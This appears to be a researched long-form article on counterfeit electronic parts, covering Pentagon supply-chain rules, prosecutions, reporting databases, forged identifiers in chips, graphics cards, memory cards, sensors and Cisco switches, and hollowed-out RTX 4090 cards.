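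The rules may also miss the riskiest sellers. Four of the seven contractors said some subcontractors resisted the new clause because they thought it did not apply to them. Two pointed out that many risky suppliers sell to smaller prime contractors, which the rules don't cover. In Defense News' *Fake parts a Pentagon supply chain problem hiding in plain sight* (2022), the Pentagon official Halimah Najieb-Locke said there were about 200,000 significant suppliers and the department could see only so far down the supply chain. The F-35 fighter alone has more than 1,700 suppliers and roughly 300,000 parts.

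Newer rules cover where parts come from as well as who sells them. *War Department Seeks Input on DFARS Rule for Printed Circuit Boards* (Jamison, 2026) describes a July 2026 proposal to stop the department from acquiring circuit boards made in certain countries and to require traceability. Such a rule depends on accurate paperwork. Texas Spectrum got the SH-60B transistors from an American company that had received them from another American company, and their Chinese origin became clear only when Senate staff asked each seller in turn.

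### Marking chips with plant DNA

In November 2012 the Defense Logistics Agency began requiring suppliers to use plant DNA to mark the microcircuits it bought. The marking company rearranges the DNA into a sequence that identifies one supplier and mixes it into an ink. The resulting mark is far harder to copy than an engraved part number. A laboratory can later swab the chip and read the sequence.

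But the DNA identifies whoever applied it, not the factory that made the chip. If a distributor unknowingly buys a remarked chip and adds its own DNA, the counterfeit has a genuine mark. The method is therefore better at tracing a fake after someone finds it than at detecting one. If the SH-60B transistors had carried DNA, an investigator could have identified the company that marked them without relying on paperwork, but the DNA wouldn't have identified earlier sellers.

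A mark is better evidence that a chip is genuine if the buyer tests the chip before applying it. GAO's auditors visited a microcircuit authentication program that the agency ran in Columbus, Ohio, where it also has an electronics test laboratory. There seems to be no public figure for how many counterfeits the DNA marks have exposed, or for how many chips with a valid mark later proved fake.

### Prosecutions of parts sellers

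Before the 2011 law, prosecutors had to use general laws on fraud and counterfeiting. The best-known early case involved VisionTech Components, which sold counterfeit chips from China between 2006 and 2010 to more than 1,000 buyers in the United States and abroad, including several major defense contractors. Prosecutors were seeking a sentence for the company's former administrative manager a few weeks before the Senate hearing.

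Peter Picone, one of the first people convicted under the new law, was sentenced to more than three years in prison for selling counterfeit chips from China and Hong Kong for use in Navy submarines, according to the Juneau Empire's *Prosecutions highlight bid to clean up defense supply chain*. Rogelio Vasquez pleaded guilty to charges including trafficking in counterfeit military goods and went to prison in 2019. His Chinese suppliers had repainted and remarked old chips, much as Sharpe described, and he sold them to a defense subcontractor, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Businessman Receives Prison Sentence for Selling Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*. Another case involved a 2015 plot to replace military Xilinx chips with look-alikes, and in a third, Onur Aksoy was sentenced to 78 months over counterfeit Cisco network equipment, Task & Purpose reported.

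Steve Kim's case involved cooling fans, but it tests the buying rules more directly than any of the chip cases. Kim sold the Defense Logistics Agency more than $3.5 million worth of fan assemblies that were counterfeit, or were used or surplus stock described as new. He made false labels for them, some with another company's trademark. When the agency asked where the fans came from, as the traceability rules tell buyers to do, Kim sent forged tracing documents, often signed with a false name. Some of the fans were in, or meant for, a nuclear submarine, an aircraft laser and a surface-to-air missile system, according to the Department of Justice. The department's *Man Sentenced for Selling $3.5M in Counterfeit and Substandard Electronics* announced a sentence of three and a half years in 2024.

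Two defense cases from 2026 also involve goods other than chips. In April a court sentenced the owner of a manufacturing company to two years in prison for supplying cheaper, nonconforming parts under 148 defense contracts, a fraud of more than $829,000 (Lyskawa, 2026, *DOD Contractor Gets 2 Years In Prison For $829K Fraud*). In November prosecutors announced an indictment of Marcelo Fascino, who allegedly sold the Army counterfeit ammunition, weapon lights and optics. *Man accused of stolen valor in scheme to sell Chinese-made weapon optics* (Roza, 2026) describes an allegedly forged letter from an optics manufacturer that was meant to convince Army buyers. No court has ruled on these allegations.

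### Do fewer reports mean fewer fakes?

The law's reporting duty relies on a shared database, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), where companies and agencies post warnings about bad parts so that others can check their own stock. The database held little before the law. AIN counts 271 GIDEP reports of suspect counterfeits for the two years in which the Senate found 1,800 cases, or 15% of the Senate's figure. Companies told the committee that they feared lawsuits, because a report had to name the supplier. Section 818 therefore protected contractors from civil suits if they had made a reasonable effort to check the part.

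Reports of counterfeit parts rose around the time of the hearing and then fell. Livingston (2013), an engineer at BAE Systems, calculated in *Counterfeit Part Reporting Trends* that if the pace of early 2013 continued, that year's total would be half that of 2011. Livingston found that ERAI's separate count did not support the explanation that counterfeits had become rarer. Nearly half of the GIDEP reports after the hearing had come from a single defense contractor. So few companies were reporting that one of them could change the national trend by changing its reporting habits.

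GAO later counted 526 reports for fiscal years 2011 to 2015, most of them from the first two years. Officials and contractors attributed the early peak to attention from Congress, which had led companies to search their old stock, and to a short period when companies could report without naming the supplier. Both would make the later years look low even if the number of new counterfeits stayed the same.

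Government agencies also failed to report many suspect parts to GIDEP. The Defense Logistics Agency filed nine reports in five years, with none in 2014 and one in 2015. The Army, the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency filed none, and said that their contractors reported for them. In a separate Navy-run system that several agencies use to record bad parts, GAO found 268 entries labelled suspect counterfeit, only 10 of which had clearly been reported to GIDEP. Some of the others may have been false alarms that were quickly cleared up. But the Defense Logistics Agency was responsible for 148 of the 268 entries, and GAO could link only one GIDEP report to them.

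The agency's procedure explains much of this. When it suspected a counterfeit, it first reported the part as merely nonconforming, in a notice that only government users could read. It used the word "counterfeit" only after a criminal investigation had confirmed it, which could take five to seven years. Boeing took less time, 19 months, but gave no notice during that period. Officials argued that an early report could warn the suspect, but criminal investigators told GAO that such cases were uncommon. A Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, reached a decision within a week to a month. It gave points for different kinds of test evidence and reported any part whose total passed a set score.

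ERAI received more than 4,000 reports of suspect counterfeits from 2011 to 2015, over seven times the GIDEP total. Part of the gap exists because ERAI also covers commercial buyers and lets companies report anonymously. But GAO's findings make it hard to treat the fall in GIDEP reports as evidence of fewer fakes. Stricter buying may have worked, but the GIDEP database was too incomplete to show it. A rule that took effect in December 2019 extended GIDEP reporting to contractors across the federal government.

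In its latest count, ERAI recorded 748 suspect or nonconforming parts for 2025, 29.1% fewer than for 2024. Most of the drop is due to a single batch of 248 parts that the US government reported in May 2024. Akhoundov points out that without that batch the decline is only 7.4%. ERAI's *2024 Annual Report* describes the government's contribution as counterfeit fan assemblies. Kim may have sold them, but ERAI does not name the seller.

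Worldwide chip sales grew by about 26% over the same year, and in the past more sales have usually meant more reports. Akhoundov suggests that the link weakened because about 35% of the growth came from advanced AI chips, which are harder to counterfeit. This can only be part of the explanation, because reports fell even though sales would still have grown by roughly 17% without those chips.

The longer comparison gives some support to the idea that fakes have become rarer. About 515 (69%) of the parts reported to ERAI in 2025 were suspect counterfeits, compared with an average of more than 800 a year from 2011 to 2015. If ERAI counted them consistently, reports have fallen by more than a third while the chip market has grown. But reporting is still voluntary and uneven. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied 80% of the 2025 reports, while equipment manufacturers, the group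 that includes the big defense contractors, supplied less than 1%. ERAI's total would miss any increase in fakes that those manufacturers found but did not report.

Even complete reporting would give buyers limited protection. About 81% of the parts reported in 2025 had never appeared in ERAI's records before, so a buyer who searched the database for their part numbers would have found no earlier warning. Demand for hard-to-find parts may also be rising again. In June 2026, a panel at the University of Maryland's yearly symposium discussed the return of rationed supplies and long delivery times, according to CALCE's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026). Those conditions send buyers to brokers.

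## Forged serial numbers and model numbers inside the device

Forgers have changed or copied the identifying numbers stored inside graphics cards, temperature sensors and network switches, and memory cards have turned up with implausible ones. These numbers therefore don't give buyers a sure way to detect false markings and forged papers, even though sanding and laser engraving a chip can't change them. How much work a forgery takes depends largely on where the manufacturer stored the number.

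### Where a device stores its number

Most complex devices contain firmware, the built-in software that runs them. Manufacturers usually store it in flash memory, which they can rewrite to fix faults after a sale. If the model number is part of the firmware, anyone who can load new firmware can also change that number, often with an ordinary PC and a free program.

A number in write-once memory is harder to change. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, for example, so a forger who wants a different number generally needs a different chip. The DS18B20, a cheap and popular digital temperature sensor, has a serial number that users are not supposed to be able to change. According to its data sheet, Maxim Integrated's *DS18B20 Programmable Resolution 1-Wire Digital Thermometer*, a 64-bit read-only memory holds each sensor's unique code.

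Fixed circuitry is harder still to forge, because changing it means manufacturing a new chip. The masks that pattern the silicon determine, for example, how many processing cores a graphics chip contains. But every chip made from the same masks has the same circuitry, so it identifies a design and not an individual part.

None of this protects a buyer from a clone, because a company that designs its own copy of a chip can store the serial number in rewritable memory even if the original manufacturer did not.

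### Intel's speed locks

In the early 1990s, Intel printed a processor's rated speed on the package, but nothing in the chip enforced it. A Pentium ran at the motherboard's clock speed times a multiplier, which the person building the computer could select. Measuring the speed did not expose a false rating, because a dishonest seller had already set the computer to run at that speed.

x86.fr's *The Odd Story of Factory-Downgraded 486s* dates the worst period of remarking from 1993 to 1998. Forgers turned many 75 MHz 486 chips into 100 MHz ones, and even more Pentium 133s and 150s into 166s or 200s. On a collectors' forum, gshv (2003), in *Fake Pentium PPGA 200 MHz processors*, described removing the lettering from a supposed Pentium 120 with a knife and acetone. The codes underneath belonged to a Pentium 75. In Intel's advance price list for June 1995, a Pentium 75 cost $255 and a Pentium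 120 cost $685, so new lettering could add up to $430 to the chip's value. Street prices were often lower, and the list may have changed before June. Still, even if the work had cost $10 a chip, it would have paid for itself about forty times over.

CPU Shack (2013) describes a milder fake from 1997, a 120 MHz laptop Pentium sold as a 166 MHz desktop one. The chip was meant to run at twice a 60 MHz clock, but the fake ran at 2.5 times a 66 MHz clock, 38% above its rating. It probably still worked, though it ran a little warm. Fakes based on 75 MHz chips were more likely to overheat and crash.

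Intel responded by limiting the multiplier. Tom's Hardware's *Important News for Overclockers* reports that one version of the Pentium 133 ignored any multiplier above two because Intel had left out a connection between the die and the package. From 1998, Intel locked the Pentium II's multiplier. With a multiplier fixed at two, the 1997 fake would have reached only about 133 MHz on the same 66 MHz clock, and its buyer could have seen that it was too slow. A forger could still raise the motherboard's clock, but that also speeds up other parts of the computer and can make it unstable.

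Sources differ on whether Intel introduced the locks mainly to stop forgers. Tom's Hardware thought the company wanted to protect its prices. Demand for slower chips was so strong that Intel was putting low ratings on many fast ones, and customers were buying these and running them at full speed. TechSpot's *Rebaged Pentium Ms show up in China* gives remarking as the supposed reason. The locks work against both practices. The TechSpot article, about relabelled laptop processors that apparently came from a shipment of samples not meant for sale, says remarking was very rare by then. Nobody seems to have counted remarked processors before and after the change, but the timing suggests that the locks worked.

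### Graphics cards with rewritten firmware

When a PC starts, it reads a short code called a device ID from the graphics card. Windows uses this code to choose a driver and display the card's name. On some older Nvidia cards, the firmware can change the code, so a seller can make an old card appear to be a newer model without opening the chip. This is much less work than replacing the graphics processor.

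Most fakes discussed on the forum of the hardware website TechPowerUp are of this kind. eidairaman1's *Fake GPUs Help Guide. Please Stop buying them* says that most supposed GTX 1050, GTX 960 and GT 730 cards contain a GF106 or GF116 chip. Nvidia used these chips in the GTS 450 and GTX 550 Ti, which were about six years older than the GTX 1050. Such cards may also have a VGA socket for old monitors, which the real model lacks, or a cooler from an earlier generation.

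Another forum member examined the driver disc that came with fake GTX 1050 Ti cards. An altered installation file on the disc recognized the false device ID and installed a driver for a different Nvidia product, the MX250, under the name of the 1050 Ti. The member blamed this mismatched driver for crashes. The same member had also repaired an AMD card on which the forger had changed only the reported memory, from 1 GB to 4 GB.

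Forum members regularly undo these forgeries at home with free software, so making one probably doesn't require much equipment. The main difficulty is matching the firmware to the card's memory chips, since the wrong version can leave the card unable to start. One member believed Nvidia had blocked such changes on newer cards. That might explain why the fakes use old chips, though old chips are also cheap.

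GPU-Z, a free program from TechPowerUp, displays the details of a graphics card. Tyson (2018) reported in October of that year that version 2.12.0 had started to flag fake Nvidia cards. The program compares the model assigned to the device ID with the chip it finds, and adds the word "FAKE" to the card's name if they don't match. It needs to recognize only the old chip, so it can also catch fakes of models that come out later. TechPowerUp's example was a supposed RTX 2060 that contains a GK106, a much older chip.

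A mismatch does not prove fraud. In *GPU-Z still say [FAKE] after flashing GTS450 to correct BIOS*, AAHC2012 loaded GTS 450 firmware to restore a GTS 450 that someone had sold as a GTX 1050 Ti. Windows installed the right driver and games ran, but GPU-Z still labelled the card [FAKE]. GPU-Z's developer, who posts as W1zzard, explained that the new device ID belonged to a card with a GF116 chip, while this one had the very similar GF106.

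GPU-Z has also flagged genuine cards as fake. In the forum thread *Why does the GPU-Z show that my graphics card is fake?*, the owner of three NVS 300 business cards asked why all three had the warning. Their device ID indicated a GT218 chip with 16 cores, but GPU-Z found a GT216 with 24. A forger would have little reason to supply a better chip than the label promised, and W1zzard concluded that Nvidia had used a different chip in production. He promised to remove the false alarm from the next version. An older version of GPU-Z, released before the fake check was added, had listed the cards as GT218s with 16 cores, presumably because it relied on the device ID.

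No one appears to have measured GPU-Z's detection or false-alarm rate on cards already known to be genuine or fake. GPU-Z's comparison is still much stronger evidence than the device ID alone, because new firmware cannot turn a GF106 into a newer chip. But the comparison does not show whether a card is new or used.

### Memory cards with false capacity or maker data

A memory card contains flash memory and a controller, a small chip that manages the memory and reports its capacity to the computer. The computer normally accepts that figure. Flashcarts Wiki's *Counterfeit MicroSD Cards*, a hobbyists' guide, warns that unofficial cards carrying brand names such as Huawei, Xiaomi and Sony are likely to have a false capacity, though it does not measure how many do.

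Suppose a card has 8 GB of memory but its controller reports 64 GB. A small test file comes back intact because it fits in the real 8 GB. Once that memory is full, the controller may discard new data or return to the beginning and overwrite the old. Checking each piece of data immediately after writing it can miss the overwriting, because it hasn't happened to that piece yet.

A full write-and-read test avoids this problem. It fills the whole card with random-looking data that doesn't repeat, and only then reads everything back. Whatever its firmware does, the card in this example can return at most 8 of the 64 GB correctly, because it has no memory to store the rest. A single repeated pattern would not work, because the overwritten parts would still look correct.

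The test erases the card and takes a little over an hour for 64 GB, at 20 MB per second for writing and 80 for reading. It shows whether the card can hold as much data as its label states, but not who made it. A worn-out genuine card can fail, and a fake-brand card that has its stated capacity will pass.

Checking the maker requires other data. In bunnie studios' *On MicroSD Problems*, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang describes an investigation that began in December 2009, when a factory was assembling the chumby One, a small internet device. An unusual number of units failed, and all of the failed units had Kingston microSD cards from one lot of about a thousand.

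Huang read the identity data from one of these cards and from a normal Kingston card. The suspect card had a production date of month zero in the year 2000, before 2 GB microSD cards existed, which suggests nobody had filled in the field. Its serial number was 2,400, while the normal card's was 2,623,720,166. Other cards in the lot also had serial numbers in the hundreds or low thousands. Huang did not recognize the suspect card's manufacturer code. Every suspect card had the same lot code on the outside, whereas on normal cards the code changed with each tray of 96.

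Huang suspected a "ghost shift", in which workers secretly run a factory's machines at night, often with material the factory has rejected. But the cards had come from an authorized Kingston distributor, and Kingston insisted they were authentic. Kingston exchanged them without explaining the strange data.

Huang then bought about ten more cards in Shenzhen's markets and dissolved the packages of several in acid. One card came from a family that was putting unbranded cards into Kingston packaging. It had the same type of controller as the suspect cards, and its serial number was only 595. Huang still hesitated to call the original cards fakes. They had false or missing identity data and worked badly, but no one established who had made them.

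A card's appearance and packaging were unreliable signs of whether it was genuine. A Samsung card from a wholesale distributor had almost no markings and looked the most suspicious of the group, but it was one of the best built. Some Shenzhen sellers took loose cards from a tray and supplied them with a hologram, a serial number and a web address for checking the number. Counterfeiters could also easily correct blank dates and very low serial numbers, so plausible data would not have shown that a card was genuine.

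### Clones of a temperature sensor

*A Note on Remote Temperature Measurements with DS18B20 Digital Sensors* (Petrich, Sæther and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the larger public surveys of a single counterfeit chip. The researchers use DS18B20 sensors to measure temperatures in ice and seawater, and became suspicious when some gave noisy readings. They bought more than 1,000 sensors and waterproof probes from authorized distributors, independent shops and more than 70 sellers on sites such as eBay and AliExpress. They recorded each sensor's serial code, how long it took to measure a temperature and how it responded to various commands. They also broke some open to photograph the die.

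The serial code has eight bytes. The first, written 28, identifies the type of sensor, the next six are the serial number, and the last is a checksum for detecting transmission errors. In recent genuine sensors, the last two bytes of the serial number were zero. This would make sense if Maxim numbers its sensors in order, because the other four bytes are enough for about 4.3 billion of them. Most of the clones had other patterns. In the table, "xx" stands for a byte that varies, and the times are for the most precise setting.

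| Type | Serial code | Time per measurement | Another difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 28-xx-xx-xx-xx-00-00-xx | 584–615 ms | Laser-marked package |
| Clone A2 | Zero bytes in other positions | 325–502 ms | Random values in the alarm settings |
| Clone B1 | Begins 28-AA, or no fixed pattern | 589–728 ms | Rewritable serial number |
| Clone B2 | Begins 28-FF | 587–697 ms | Markings of the Chinese firm 7Q-Tek on the die |
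| Clone C | Begins 28-FF-64 | 28–30 ms | Settings memory that survives only about eight changes |
| Clone D1 | 77-91 or 46-92 in the fourth and fifth bytes | 11 ms | Rewritable serial number |
| Clone D2 | Pairs such as 79-97 in the middle bytes | 462–523 ms | Reads 25 °C at power-up instead of 85 °C |

Timing alone would expose clones C and D1, but it would miss many B sensors, whose times overlap with the genuine range. Another test uses a byte that the data sheet describes only as reserved. In genuine sensors, its value changes with the temperature reading in a fixed way. That test catches most clones but misses A2, whose byte behaves exactly as it does in the genuine part. The serial code catches A2. A completely random serial number would match the genuine pattern in only about one in 65,000 sensors.

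Petrich and colleagues concluded that, as of 2019, checking the serial pattern and looking for a letter P in the small round dent on the package were apparently enough to tell whether a recently made sensor was genuine. They still advised testing the sensor's behavior, because anyone can write a new serial number into two of the clone types. On D1, a seller could even change the byte that identifies the type of sensor.

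It isn't clear whether clones have since copied the genuine pattern. The 2019 survey evidently found none that had, and no later survey of the same size seems to exist. Petrich (2024) was still updating *classify_fake_DS18B20*, a program that sorts the sensors by type, and other hobbyist software now distinguishes about a dozen types. Copying the pattern would take almost no effort on sensors with a rewritable number, so the 2019 serial test may well have become less reliable.

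GXCAS and 7Q-Tek made the B dies. Some of these sensors had the firm's own name on the package, so they were clones but not counterfeits. Others were counterfeits because they had the name Dallas, the company that developed the DS18B20 before Maxim bought it. Some genuine chips from unauthorized sellers were faulty because they had lost their calibration data, and they gave readings of about −39 °C at room temperature.

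Petrich and colleagues recommend assuming that any sensor not bought from an authorized distributor is counterfeit until tests show otherwise. A waterproof probe on eBay often cost less than the bare sensor did from an authorized distributor.

### Counterfeit Cisco switches

Cisco gives each network device a unique serial number, and on some models its software checks whether the hardware is genuine. In fall 2019, an IT company updated the software on its Cisco Catalyst 2960-X switches, and some of them stopped working. A message warned that Cisco might not have made them, and going back to the old software did not fix them.

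The company called in the security firm F-Secure, which compared two counterfeit switches with a genuine one. Janushkevich (2020), in *The Fake Cisco*, found small differences on the outside. The counterfeits' port numbers were bright white instead of grey, and some of the text was misaligned. Inside, both lacked Cisco's holographic sticker. One had an extra component on its circuit board, and on the other someone had used a laser to remove the markings from two chips. But the genuine switch was a later version of the same model, so a few differences, such as the brand of flash memory, may be unrelated to counterfeiting.

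The main software on the counterfeit that still worked was identical to Cisco's official release, so a buyer who checked only that software would have found nothing wrong. The forgers had bypassed the authenticity checks, in one of the switches by exploiting a previously unknown weakness in a security component. F-Secure concluded with reasonable confidence that the counterfeits contained no back door for spying.

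Janushkevich also compared the serial numbers shown on screen at start-up with those on the labels. A mismatch indicates that someone has replaced a part, possibly in an honest repair. A match is also weak evidence, because a forger can print the stored numbers on the labels.

The prosecution of Onur Aksoy involved the same kind of forgery on a commercial scale. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Onur Aksoy* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022), suppliers in China and Hong Kong altered older or cheaper Cisco devices to pass as expensive models. The indictment says they added pirated software and components to get around Cisco's checks, and often used serial numbers that Cisco had already given to genuine products. Aksoy pleaded guilty to conspiracy and mail fraud in 2023 and agreed to pay Cisco $100 million, according to *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months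 in Prison* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024).

The indictment alleges that Aksoy bought the devices for up to 99% less than Cisco's list price and sold them for 60 to 88% less. A switch with a list price of $10,000 could therefore cost Aksoy as little as $100 and sell for $1,200 to $4,000. That $100 would have to cover the old hardware, the alterations, the labels, the packaging and the supplier's profit.

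A second New Jersey case shows how forgers can learn from a failed forgery. Cisco devices contain codes that relate to where they were made. According to the criminal complaint in *United States of America v. Musa Karaman* (Pinches, 2022), a customer noticed in late 2019 that some devices had codes for a factory that had never made that product. The customer sent the list of codes to the seller, Israfil Demir, as proof that the goods were counterfeit. Demir allegedly passed the list to two Chinese suppliers so that they could avoid the mistake, and told one of them that if they did, "nobody can understand they are fake or not". Demir, Musa Karaman and a third man later pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three New Jersey Men Admit Participating in Conspiracy to Traffic Counterfeit Computer*.

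### Which identifiers were hardest to forge

These cases suggest a rough order, from the least demanding forgery to the most.

1. Speed grades on early Pentiums. A forger needed only to replace the lettering, because the chip would run at the false speed if it could.
2. Model numbers and capacities in writable firmware. These required a computer, suitable software and some knowledge of the device. Hobbyists can do the same work on graphics cards.
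3. The identity of a Cisco switch. Copying a serial number was easy, but the forger also had to get past the hardware checks, which took real expertise and sometimes extra components. Once someone had worked out a method, others could apply it cheaply.
4. The read-only serial number of a DS18B20. Clone makers avoided the problem by designing and manufacturing a new chip. That costs a great deal at the start but very little per sensor.
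5. The complete behavior of a circuit. Each clone of the DS18B20 matched the original in some respects, but none of the six types in the 2019 survey matched it in all of them.

The order of the third and fourth is debatable. Designing a chip costs far more than altering one switch, but a clone maker can spread that cost over millions of sensors.

### Copied numbers and duplicates

A copied serial number passes a simple lookup because the manufacturer did issue it, but to a different device. The serial number on a sticker moved from one server to another passes for the same reason.

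Counterfeiters can get valid serial numbers from the manufacturer's lookup service. From 2005 to 2006, Christopher Myers and Timothy Weatherly imported network equipment from China and sold it as Cisco equipment from a warehouse in Kansas. The Register's *Two US men charged with running phony Cisco biz* (2009) put the alleged proceeds at $1 million. According to SecurityWeek, Myers later admitted that they had obtained legitimate serial numbers from Cisco's confidential verification site.

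A secret key locked inside the genuine chip could prove the chip's identity by letting it compute the correct response to a new challenge each time, and a forger who copies only the number does not get this key.

Without such a key, duplicate serial numbers are the best evidence of copying. Cisco's Smart Net support contract covers only one device per serial number. If a counterfeit has the same number as a device that is already covered, its owner cannot buy a contract. Some of Aksoy's customers complained that their devices were not eligible for Smart Net, though the indictment does not give the reason in each case.

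In August 2019, an employee of Aksoy's company sent a group chat a photograph of two boxes in the company's stock with identical serial numbers and the message "Big problem". Someone in the chat then suggested having the company's system flag duplicates. TechTarget's *Counterfeit scheme trafficked in $1 billion in Cisco gear* reports that the indictment alleges the group also used a fake business in Bolivia to check serial numbers against Smart Net and avoid accidental duplicates.

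The chance of noticing a duplicate depends on how many devices one person can compare. Suppose a forger has 1,000 valid numbers and picks one at random for each device. A customer who buys 10 devices has about a 4% chance of receiving two with the same number. With 40 devices the chance is slightly more than half, and with 100 it is over 99%. A manufacturer that sees registrations from every customer is therefore much more likely to notice one than any single buyer is.

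A careful forger can avoid reusing serial numbers, so that each counterfeit shares its number only with the original device. Nobody will then notice the duplicate unless both owners register their devices or ask for support. Even then, the duplicate shows that at least one device has a false number, but not which one. Under Smart Net's rule, if the counterfeit's owner buys coverage first, Cisco may turn away the owner of the genuine device.

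## Graphics cards with swapped, missing or imitation processors

Between late 2023 and October 2026, repair shops opened several supposed Nvidia RTX 4090 cards that could not produce a picture, unlike the cards with false firmware described above, which usually can. Some had no processor, some had the wrong one, and two had a piece of plastic or metal in place of the processor.

A graphics card is a circuit board with a graphics processor and memory chips, covered by a large cooler. The RTX 4090, released in 2022 at $1,599, has an AD102 processor and twelve chips of GDDR6X, a fast type of memory. The processor's die has no plastic over it, and its marking is on the silicon itself. The die sits on a small carrier board called the substrate, surrounded by tiny capacitors. A buyer has to remove the cooler to see the processor or the memory chips.

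The table lists the best-described RTX 4090 cases. A dash means that the reports give no price.

| Date | Card and price | Under the cooler | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the end of 2023 | MSI, Hong Kong, $1,660 | No processor, several memory chips missing | Fans did not spin, no picture |
| January 2024 | Asus, Amazon returns, about $2,000 | AD103, the RTX 4080's processor | The processor itself, a fake anti-tamper sticker |
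| April 2024 | MSI, Facebook Marketplace, – | No processor or memory | Opening the card |
| Later in 2024 | Asus, – | Older GA102 engraved as AD102 | Abnormal resistance, wrong memory chips |
| March 2025 | Palit, China, $530 | GA102 engraved as AD102 | Capacitor layout, unmarked memory |
| June 2025 | Three cards, China, $1,394 each | Older processors engraved as AD102 | Position of a QR code; color of one substrate |
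| 2025 | Asus, eBay, – | No processor or memory | No picture, then opening the card |
| April 2026 | Asus, eBay, – | GA102 engraved as AD102, sanded memory | Solder pad and memory surfaces under a microscope, capacitor layout |
| June 2026 | Asus, China, $222 | Plastic die, scrap memory | Date code implying 2030, wrong font, no QR code |
| October 2026 | Bare board, Russia, $350 | Metal die, false memory | Color and surface of the substrate |

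Most of these cases come from repairers who film their work for YouTube or its Chinese counterpart, Bilibili. They see mainly cards that don't work, so a fake that satisfied its buyer would probably never reach them. Clever fakes also make more interesting videos than ordinary faults such as blown fuses. The cases therefore show what forgers can do, but they can't be used to estimate how common such fakes are.

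### Cards with nothing under the cooler

Tom's Hardware's *Hong Kong RTX 4090 buyer shocked as purchase lacked GPU and VRAM* describes a buyer who met the seller in person as a precaution. The card looked just like the one in the online listing. At home its lights came on, but it produced no picture, and a repairer found that the processor was missing.

In April 2024, the American shop Northwest Repair found the same thing in a card from Facebook Marketplace. McLoughlin reports in *Broken and GPU-less RTX 4090s are being sold secondhand by scammers* that some people buy RTX 4090s for parts at about $200 and resell them as working cards. The hardware news site Wccftech describes another buyer who paid about $1,000 for an empty board.

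In 2025 a repairer at another shop, Northridge Fix, said that stripped RTX 4090s arrived there all the time. No count supports this, but these reports contain no better indication of how common such cards are. Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* adds that some sellers now ask realistic prices for stripped cards, so a normal price is no longer reassuring.

Sellers have since done the same with the RTX 5090, the next model. *Снаружи — RTX 5090, внутри — пустота* (Dexter, 2026) describes two buyers in Germany who paid €1,800 and €2,250 for cards without a processor or memory and probably bought them from the same seller. The first buyer, whose model cost about €5,000 new, met the seller in person but could not test the card on the spot. In the United States, an Amazon customer paid a third-party seller $4,193 for a used RTX 5090 that had no circuit board inside,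 according to TweakTown's *Redditor buys RTX 5090 for around $4,000 from Amazon* (2026).

### Where the processors went

The missing processors were worth removing because Chinese companies wanted them for AI work. In November 2023, new US export rules stopped Nvidia from shipping the RTX 4090 to China without a license, and its price there rose above $2,700. On a Baidu forum, a visitor to a Chinese factory posted photographs and an account of workers taking apart cards that had reportedly arrived before the ban and moving the processors and memory to new boards.

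The new boards made the cards easier to use in servers. A gaming RTX 4090 takes up three or four slots, mostly because of its cooler. Mujtaba, in *Chinese Factories Dismantling Thousands of NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 “Gaming” GPUs*, reports that the rebuilt cards took up two slots and that the factories tested them with AI software before shipping them. The old boards and coolers went to the second-hand market. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* says they sometimes sold for less than $50, and Zuhair, in *Scammers Selling GPU & Memory-Less Graphics Cards In China*, gives a price of $20 to $50 each.

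Later conversions also doubled the memory, from 24 to 48 GB, which lets a card run larger AI models. The Russian technician Viktor Veklich, known as VIK-on, demonstrated the process on an MSI card. He moved the processor and its twelve memory chips to a new board with room for twelve more, then loaded leaked firmware modified to accept the extra memory.

Tom's Hardware calculated that the parts for a converted card cost $2,029: $1,599 for a card at its original price, $142 for a kit containing the board and cooler, and $288 for twelve extra memory chips at $24 each. The finished card sells in China for about $3,320, which leaves $1,291 for labor, equipment and profit. That would fall to $190 if the converter paid $2,700 for the original card, the price in China in late 2023.

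Because the margin is so thin, the price of the leftover parts matters. A bare board and a cooler, sold honestly, bring in $20 to $50 each, or $40 to $100 together. The Hong Kong seller got $1,660 for little more than those parts, at least sixteen times as much.

There is good evidence that RTX 4090 processors were put onto boards for AI work. Besides the factory photographs, it includes a Russian YouTuber's teardown of a finished 48 GB card, supplied by a shop that was selling it for $4,400. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* reports that the card ran AI models and games with Nvidia's ordinary driver. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reports that data centers with too much capacity were selling 48 GB versions of the 4090D, a model made for China, for about $2,735 to $5,470.

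Nobody appears to have traced a particular stripped card back to those factories. The Hong Kong case came only weeks after the factory photographs, which is consistent with a link, but empty cards also come from other sources. Repairers take processors from dead cards to fix others. Tom's Hardware describes a customer who bought a working RTX 4090 on eBay, removed the processor and memory, and returned the rest to the seller.

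### Older processors engraved as AD102

An empty board is obvious to anyone who removes the cooler, so some forgers install a different processor. The January 2024 card had an AD103, from the cheaper RTX 4080. Digital Trends' *Watch out — fake RTX 4090s are being sold on Amazon* describes a cracked board, a melted power connector and burned parts. The customer had bought the card as a return with "shipping damage", which gave the seller an excuse for its condition.

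The GA102 makes a better substitute. Nvidia used it in the RTX 3080 Ti, 3090 and 3090 Ti, the generation before the RTX 4090. Its die measures 628 square millimetres, about 3% more than the 608 of the RTX 4090's AD102. The two chips are also pin-compatible, meaning that their solder connections match. TweakTown's *There's a new GeForce RTX 4090 scam* explains that the RTX 3090 Ti was in effect a test run for the RTX 4090. Older memory chips fit too, because GDDR6X has the same packaging as several other types.

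Sources disagree about whether a GA102 could run on an RTX 4090 board. heise online's *Almost perfect forgery* says that it cannot, because the older chip is wired differently. Some 48 GB cards have a working AD102 on a board much like that of the RTX 3090, which suggests that the two designs are close. But those cards put the newer chip on the older style of board, which someone may have adapted. None of the documented fakes worked, and the forger needed only a chip that physically fitted the board.

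A forger who did not need a working card could also use dead chips. A working GA102, the RTX 3080 Ti's processor, could be sold legitimately, since a complete card still cost around $700 in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* notes that polishing the old marking off bare silicon can damage the chip, which matters little if the chip is already dead.

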